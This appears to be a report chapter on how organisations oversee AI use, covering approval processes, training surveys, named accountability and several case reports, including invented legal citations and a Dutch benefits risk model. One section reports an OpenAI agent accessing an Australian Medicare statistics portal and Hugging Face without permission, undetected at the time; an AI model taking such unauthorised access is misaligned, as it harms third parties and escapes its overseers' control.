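A committee can approve narrow systems one use at a time. A proposal for a credit-scoring system states the system's purpose, the customers it covers, its measured error rate and who will monitor it. When the same committee approves a chat assistant, it approves a licence, and staff decide afterwards what to use it for. If each of 500 employees tried one new task a month and every task needed approval, the committee would have to consider 6,000 proposals a year. It would soon start approving proposals without reading them, or staff would stop submitting them.

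Refusing the licence would not solve the problem. Wickett-Whyte, Tulasiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *AI Skills for Life and Work*, a research series supported by the UK government, note that employees can start using tools such as ChatGPT on their own initiative. Even organisations that have not adopted AI therefore need rules about it. They summarise a survey of 1,189 UK adults from early 2024, in which 36 per cent of those in work had used AI for work in the past month. If a loan officer uses a private account, the bank has no record of what she asked or which customer's data she pasted in.

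Approving conditions instead of tasks may be more workable. Employees could use the assistant freely for work that they can check themselves and that nobody else relies on. Once a colleague or customer relies on the output, as with the loan officer's payslip prompt, the task would go on a list with a named tester. The committee might then discuss 20 tasks a year. An integrator could also sort the assistant's logs by task to find popular uses that nobody reported. This approach depends on employees judging which tasks they can check, but many of the consultants in the 2023 experiment did not notice that GPT-4 had failed on the brand case.

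Many firms are much less systematic than this. *AI Adoption Research*, from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, includes interviews with 100 businesses. Small firms often chose AI tools by trial and error, and one described its decisions as "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Mid-sized and large firms more often calculated the return on investment. That calculation can overstate the return if it omits the time spent checking the AI's output. If the assistant saves 40 minutes per contract but checking takes 30, the bank saves 100 hours a month, not 400, on its 600 contracts.

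### Training and leaders' knowledge

The OECD's *AI and skills*, a brief that draws on several surveys, reports that more than half of workers who use AI say their employer paid for training. Trained workers were also more likely to say that AI had improved their performance, and the OECD concludes that training is worthwhile. But workers were judging their own performance, so someone who now missed more errors without realising it could still have given a positive answer. Employers that pay for training may also buy better tools, which could explain some of the reported improvement.

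The OECD also found that, among small and medium-sized firms that used generative AI and lacked certain skills, nearly 40 per cent said the technology helped make up for the gap. A firm without a lawyer, for example, can use it to summarise a contract but may have nobody who can tell whether the summary is wrong. The finding does not show how these firms check the results.

Procter's (2026) evidence review for *AI Skills for Life and Work* covers 176 publications. He found limited evidence on people's AI skills at work, so he relied on employer surveys and on job advertisements, which show what employers want rather than what their staff can do.

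In the employer survey for *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Douglas and Radukic, 2026), 79 per cent of employers rated their senior leaders' understanding of staffing needs as good. Only 36 per cent gave that rating to their leaders' understanding of how their industry uses AI, and 34 per cent to their ability to spot new opportunities for AI. A director who can find uses for an AI assistant may still be bad at judging whether her staff can check its work. Only 11 per cent of employers had arranged or taken any AI training in the previous year.

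Newer surveys of training provide weaker evidence. The Access Group's *Study indicates Britain's workforce is winging it with AI in the workplace* (2026) reports a YouGov poll in which most British employees who used AI at work had never received formal training in it. The Access Group sells business software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

For *What Works for AI Upskilling in the UK*, Ameen (2026) surveyed mainly business owners and senior managers. Cost was a major barrier to training for 42 per cent, and fear of failing in technical areas for 32 per cent. But she recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of their organisations, 97 per cent already used AI, compared with 16 per cent in DSIT's telephone survey a year earlier. Growth in adoption is unlikely to explain the difference. Ameen accepts that her sample does not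 fully represent the UK economy but regards its focus on firms active in AI as a strength.

### Named responsibility

The best figures on who is accountable for AI come from finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey that the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. According to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024), 84 per cent of firms had a person accountable for their AI framework, and 72 per cent said their executive leadership was accountable for AI uses. Most firms named three or more accountable people or bodies.

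Naming three people can work well if one is responsible for the supplier, one for testing and one for daily use. If all three are responsible for "AI" in general, a loan officer who finds a faulty summary may not know whom to tell, and each of the three may expect the others to act.

A named executive may also know too little to do the job. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England raised the same concern in evidence to the UK Parliament, perhaps especially about models that firms get from third parties. The firms were answering their regulators and had a reason to make their governance look good, so their admission of partial understanding is more convincing than their reports of accountability.

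The survey also found that foundation models, the large models behind products such as chat assistants, made up 17 per cent of AI use cases. This figure may understate how much of the work that needs checking comes from general-purpose systems, because a bank might count its narrow credit-scoring system and its general-purpose assistant as one use case each, even if staff give the assistant 200 different tasks.

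Some employers blur responsibility by treating AI as a member of staff. Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals (reported in Fortune, 2026). Nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union described AI as a teammate or employee, and more than a fifth listed AI agents on their organisation chart. The consultancy, which earns money from advising companies on AI, warned against the practice. A bank can't discipline an AI agent, even one on its organisation chart, so a person still has to answer for the agent's refunds.

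The table shows who took part in the main surveys and how far the results separate kinds of AI.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | Kinds of AI |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Employers, managers and workers in several surveys; newest data from late 2024 | Separate surveys on AI in general, generative AI and software that manages workers |
| Fenton and colleagues | 801 UK employers, March to June 2024 | Use of some products separate; ratings of leaders cover all AI |
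| Bank of England | 118 financial firms, published November 2024 | Foundation models separate; main accountability figures cover all AI |
| DSIT | Technology leads at 3,500 UK firms, February to May 2025 | Use separate by technology; main figure on checking covers all AI |
| The Access Group | British employees, published March 2026 | Main training figure covers all AI |
| Ameen | 536 responses, mostly from owners and senior managers, published June 2026 | Main figures on training barriers cover all AI |

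Even DSIT's categories do not separate narrow from general-purpose systems. 85 per cent of AI-using firms reported its largest category, "natural language processing and text generation", which could include both the bank's complaint sorter and its chat assistant. Many of the businesses interviewed were also unsure which technology their tools used. None of these surveys tested what directors know, so the ratings of senior leaders by Fenton and colleagues come closest to measuring expertise on boards.

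### Executives who consulted ChatGPT

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), published in Harvard Business Review, describes an experiment that tested executives as users of a chatbot, not as overseers of one. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent chart of Nvidia's share price and privately forecast the price one month ahead. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the share in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to colleagues. Afterwards, everyone made a second forecast.

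Executives who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by about $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by about $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. This is a weak sign, since some executives may have copied a precise figure from the chatbot.

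The shift in forecasts is a stronger result than the difference in accuracy, because only the accuracy result depends on what happened to the share price. As an invented example, suppose both groups' forecasts averaged $140 at first, then moved to $145.11 in the ChatGPT group and $137.80 in the discussion group. If the share price then fell to $135, the discussion group's average would be closer, at $2.80 too high against $10.11. If the price rose to $150, the ChatGPT group's average would be closer, at $4.89 too low against $12.20. Because everyone forecast the same share, the study does little to show which method works better for other shares, even with hundreds of participants.

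*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect a similar bias elsewhere. It found that language models predicted that recent trends in share returns would continue, although individual shares' returns tend to reverse. The models' forecasts were also too optimistic, and their confidence ranges were too narrow. The executives may well have picked up this optimism from ChatGPT. However, the paper also found that the models resembled people in some of this behaviour, so executives who discuss forecasts with colleagues could encourage each other to make the same mistake.

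The experiment also had no group that reconsidered alone, so we cannot tell how much using ChatGPT hurt and how much colleagues helped. Çelebi passes on the advice to consult AI first and then debate its findings as a team. That sounds sensible, but the experiment did not test it. The version of ChatGPT used had no live market data, which an executive could give a chatbot today.

No group used a narrow forecasting model with a known error rate, so the experiment can't show whether executives would have trusted one too much as well. Forecasting a share price is also a poor test of senior managers' main work with AI, because it doesn't show whether they would forbid a risky use, give staff enough time to check the AI's output, or put the right person in charge.

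### Reported checking and measured checking

In DSIT's survey, 84 per cent of businesses using AI reported at least some human input or checking of its outputs, 67 per cent reported a significant amount, and 2 per cent reported none. The interviewers spoke to the person responsible for technology, so the answers cover, at best, the uses that this person knows about. DSIT acknowledges that this approach cannot reveal "shadow AI", which staff use without the organisation's knowledge.

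A manager can also honestly report significant checking when much of the work goes unchecked. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of code changes had no human review in April 2026, and people approved many of the others without comment. Reviewers who look at everything may still miss most of the difficult errors, as in *Bias in the Loop*. These findings come from other organisations, so they do not prove DSIT's respondents wrong. To test the respondents' answers, researchers would have to compare them with records from the same firms.

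Ratings of skill have a similar weakness. Fenton and colleagues found that 61 per cent of employers with staff who worked with AI rated those staff as good at keeping information safe. In a separate survey, only 19 per cent of full-time workers felt confident about this. Some of the gap arises because the workers' survey included people who did not use AI at work and asked about their day-to-day lives. Neither survey tested people's skills, so we don't know which result was closer to the truth.

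Fifty-seven per cent of the employers also rated their staff as good at judging whether AI information was accurate. To know that, an employer would need some idea of how many errors staff had missed. Employees cannot report that number, because someone who does not recognise that a guarantee clause is missing will not know she overlooked it. Confidence can accompany worse judgement, as it seems to have done among some of the Greek teachers and the executives who consulted ChatGPT.

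A bank could test its directors and senior managers instead of asking them to rate themselves. For the credit score, it could give directors a report that shows a low overall error rate but a much higher one for self-employed applicants, then see who asks about the difference. For the chat assistant, it could ask each head of department to name the ten tasks that staff give it most often, and compare the answers with the logs. A head who names only four of the ten is probably not allowing time to check the other six. The logs would not cover use through private accounts, so the bank would also need to survey staff anonymously about what they use.

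## Case reports: which errors got through and who answered for them

Employees cannot report errors they missed in a survey, but an opponent, a journalist or a customer may find them later. Judgments, inquiries and the parties' own statements may then show what the error was, who could have caught it, why they did not, and who bore the consequences. Published cases cannot be used to estimate error rates, because they include only errors that someone found and over-represent those that are easy to prove. An opposing lawyer can establish in minutes that a citation is false, but a contract summary may never be compared with the contract.

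### The Dutch risk model

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a narrow system to choose which childcare benefit applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model learned from past correct and incorrect applications and gave each new one a risk score. Officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax authority's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

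The official received no explanation of a high score and could check only the application in question. Only the developers and their managers could compare scores across many applications and see that the model singled out non-Dutch parents.

Their records might have misled them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 per cent of applications from each group contain a mistake, but officials check half of the non-Dutch parents' applications and a tenth of the others. For every 1,000 applications from each group, they will find 50 mistakes among the non-Dutch parents and 10 among the others. A model that treats unchecked applications as correct would rate non-Dutch parents as five times as risky. Checking a random sample from each group would have shown that the rates were equal.

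The model was only part of the scandal. Many families came under suspicion through investigations of childminding agencies instead. The tax authority also read the law so strictly that parents who could not document a small part of their costs might have to repay a whole year's benefit, and the highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. As a result, a wrongly suspected family could end up tens of thousands of euros in debt when it might otherwise have only had to spend an afternoon on paperwork.

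At least one person inside the tax authority objected. In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser, wrote that the authority had wronged a group of families in one of the agency investigations and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow her advice. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, she had epistemic access but no causal power.

The parents suffered most. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 criticised ministers, parliament, the courts and the tax authority, and the government resigned a month later. The state offered affected parents €30,000 each, and the Data Protection Authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

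### Allegations about a tool that predicts length of care

nH Predict, another narrow system, estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or similar facility after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estates of two patients sued UnitedHealth Group, the American insurer whose subsidiary naviHealth used it. They allege that the insurer ended payments on the basis of estimates that were too short, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from them. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to decide coverage, and says that it serves as a guide for families and care providers.

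If the allegations are true, employees and the insurer's physicians could have noticed that a patient still needed care, but the employees risked their jobs by acting on it. The patients and their families had to pay for further care themselves or go without.

In February 2025, a federal judge ruled on the insurer's request to dismiss the case. No court had yet tested this account, and the judge had to assume the alleged facts were true when deciding whether the claims could succeed. He dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law takes precedence, but let those for breach of contract proceed. The insurer had told customers in its documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, so the dispute is partly about whether they did.

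A US Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealthcare's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 per cent in 2020 to 22.7 per cent in 2022. The finding does not establish that nH Predict caused the refusals.

The complaint's best-known figure, an error rate of 90 per cent, comes from refusals that patients appealed. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would go unreviewed. The true share of wrong refusals could therefore be anywhere from 0.18 per cent to almost 100 per cent. A wrong refusal also does not prove that the estimate was wrong, since an employee may have misused an accurate one.

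### Invented citations in court

The High Court of Justice's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) deals with two English cases of false citations. In the first, a trainee barrister argued that a council had to house a homeless man while it reviewed its decision about him. She cited five court cases that do not exist and wrote that the law "requires" councils to provide such housing, when under the statute they "may" do so.

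The council's solicitor looked for the five cases and could not find them. The barrister could have checked for them on the free National Archives website. The law centre that instructed her did not normally check barristers' citations, because it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister might rely on cases that did not exist. When the council complained, the barrister drafted a reply that dismissed the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the centre's solicitor approved it after changing only "me" and "I" to "we".

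Nobody established whether she had used AI. She denied it, but later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. In the court's view, either she had deliberately included false citations, or she had used generative AI and her denial was untrue.

The second case, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank, certainly involved AI. The client had done legal research partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor put it before the court without checking it. A judge's assistant went through 45 citations and found that 18 of the cases did not exist, including one attributed to the judge who was hearing the application. Many of the other 27 lacked the quoted passages or did not support the argument. Looking up the case names would have exposed the 18 invented cases, but finding the other errors required reading the cases.

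The court held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources, such as official law reports, before using them in their work. The duty also covers lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's. In the court's view, telling the AI tool not to answer when unsure does not replace checking. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 American case that made the problem famous, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the missing cases, and the lawyer responded by asking ChatGPT to summarise them.

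In the housing case, the barrister and the law centre each had to pay £2,000 towards the council's costs. The High Court referred her, the centre's solicitor and the solicitor in the bank case to their regulators. It found grounds to start contempt proceedings against the barrister but did not do so, partly because she was so junior and partly because others may have failed to train and supervise her. It cleared the law centre's paralegal, who had sent the "cosmetic errors" email on her supervisor's instructions.

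### More filings and heavier sanctions

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court cases involving material that AI invented. It had grown to more than 500 cases by November 2025. The growth could reflect more use of AI, more careful opponents or both. We cannot turn the count into a rate because we do not know how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

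Some American courts have imposed harsher sanctions than the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. In July 2025, a federal judge in Alabama removed three lawyers from a case and publicly reprimanded them after one of them added false citations from ChatGPT to court filings. The three included a senior partner who had not checked the filings. In September 2025, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of 23 quotations from cases were false. The court refused to compensate the other side, whose lawyers had not noticed the false quotations either.

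That refusal matters for the evidence as well as for the lawyers. Litigation has unusually strong checks, by a paid opponent and then a judge, but false quotations can still get past the opponent.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In 2025, the Australian government's employment department published a report by the consultancy Deloitte, for which it had agreed to pay about A$440,000, on a computer system that penalises people on unemployment benefits for missing their obligations. The report cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

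Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book he had never heard of, on a topic outside her field. A general reader would have had little reason to doubt the citation, since the title was plausible and the professor was real.

Deloitte's staff and the department could both have looked up the references before publication. No public inquiry has explained why neither caught the errors. Perhaps each assumed the other had checked, or perhaps reviewers read the argument and skipped the reference list. The corrected version, which listed 127 sources instead of 141, disclosed that Deloitte had used a GPT-4o model for part of the work.

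Deloitte refunded the final instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but only someone with access to the underlying analysis could confirm it. Rudge doubted readers could trust recommendations made on such a basis.

### An airline and its chatbot

In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the business user had no part in the error. A customer whose grandmother had died asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot's answer linked to the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

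Whoever set up or maintained the chatbot could have found the error by asking it common questions and comparing the answers with the policy. Air Canada did not explain what checks it had made. When the customer complained, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. The airline also argued that the customer could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site, but the tribunal held that he had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

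The Air Canada case often appears in discussions of generative AI, but the tribunal did not settle what technology the chatbot used, because the airline gave no information about it. The customer used it on 11 November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so it may well have been an older system that chose from scripted answers. The technology did not affect the outcome, since the tribunal would have held the airline responsible for the same mistake on an ordinary web page. The decision came from a small-claims tribunal in one Canadian province and does not bind courts elsewhere, though they could easily apply its reasoning.

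### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without permission. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards, and the breach happened during training and evaluation, so only OpenAI's developers were in a position to supervise it.

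OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. It documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company had begun looking through past incidents after its agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face. Services Australia, which runs the portal, had not noticed the breach either. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed before a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's message, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

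That message came another month later, on 10 September, when OpenAI emailed a public address for reporting security problems. The agency's staff saw it about a day and a half later. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He also said that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so had looked for technical counterparts rather than ministers, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports.

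Kwon's evidence explains the late notice better than the missed breach, but the changes he described suggest what was lacking. OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in ways they are not meant to, and notifies affected parties before it has all the facts. Kwon said this had allowed it to warn New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. He was speaking for a company that faced new regulation, so an independent test of the alarm would be better evidence.

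OpenAI is using AI models to review about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, more than people could check by reading logs. The review costs more than US$500,000 a day. Because it relies on models, OpenAI's developers also need to know how often those models miss a breach.

OpenAI apologised but has faced no penalty. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics also reports that the agent broke no current law, although no court has ruled on this.

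The Australian government has since proposed holding developers accountable for such failures. In November 2026, it announced plans for mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that could impose penalties, which are due to go before parliament in 2027 (The Standard, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). It is also considering making it a crime for companies to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*). The parliamentary committee wants independent experts to work inside leading AI companies and report incidents, which would make the public less dependent on developers to disclose them (Xinhua, *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies*, 2026).

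### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, and that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The title compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot switched itself off after the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions for which automation had given them little practice. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots.

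A case fits Elish's description only if the nearest person had little control and took the blame anyway. The table applies this test.

| Case | Person nearest the error | That person's control | Who answered for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch risk model | Official who checked a flagged file | Over the file, but not the model | The government and the tax authority |
| nH Predict | Employee who used the estimate | Little, if the allegations are true | Not settled; the insurer is the defendant |
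| *Ayinde* | Barrister who drafted the claim | Full control over her citations | The barrister, the law centre and its solicitor |
| Deloitte | Staff who wrote the report | Probably full control over the references | The firm |
| *Moffatt* | Customer who asked the question | None over the answer | The airline |
| OpenAI | Developers who ran the agent | Limited without live monitoring | The company, by apologising |

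None of the six cases clearly shows a moral crumple zone. In *Moffatt*, the airline tried to make the customer bear the loss, and the tribunal stopped it. The Dutch parents suffered because of a system they could not influence, but Elish's term covers the people who operate a system, not the people it makes decisions about. The employees in the nH Predict case would be the closest example if the court accepts the allegations about discipline.

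Six cases cannot show that junior staff are rarely blamed for AI errors, especially as published cases tend to miss such blame. If a bank blames a loan officer for a faulty score and she quietly loses her job, no judgment or inquiry will record it. Organisations with enough money to be worth suing are more likely to appear in published cases than their junior staff.

Lawyers have a good reply to Elish about professional work. A barrister's signature is valuable because a court can rely on it, and it would lose that value if she could blame her software. The duty to check what she signs is fair because she can fulfil it. At five minutes each, checking the 45 citations in the bank case would have taken the solicitor less than four hours, in a dispute over £89.4 million. The High Court also matched blame to control quite closely when it cleared the paralegal and referred her supervisor.

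The reply is weaker when people must sign for more than they can check. Suppose a bank makes a loan officer sign off on 100 credit scores a day, then blames her because the model underrates self-employed people. She could not have seen that pattern by reviewing files one at a time, so her signature would shift blame for the model's error onto her, as Elish describes.

Heavy workloads and poor supervision can let errors through even where checking is possible. The barrister in *Ayinde* said she had a very busy practice and nobody had checked her written work, though her chambers dispute that she lacked supervision. The High Court of Justice did not accept this as an excuse, but it asked her regulator to examine how her chambers had supervised her and allocated her work. It also warned heads of chambers and managing partners that, in future cases, courts can ask what practical measures they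 took to make sure their lawyers check what AI produces.
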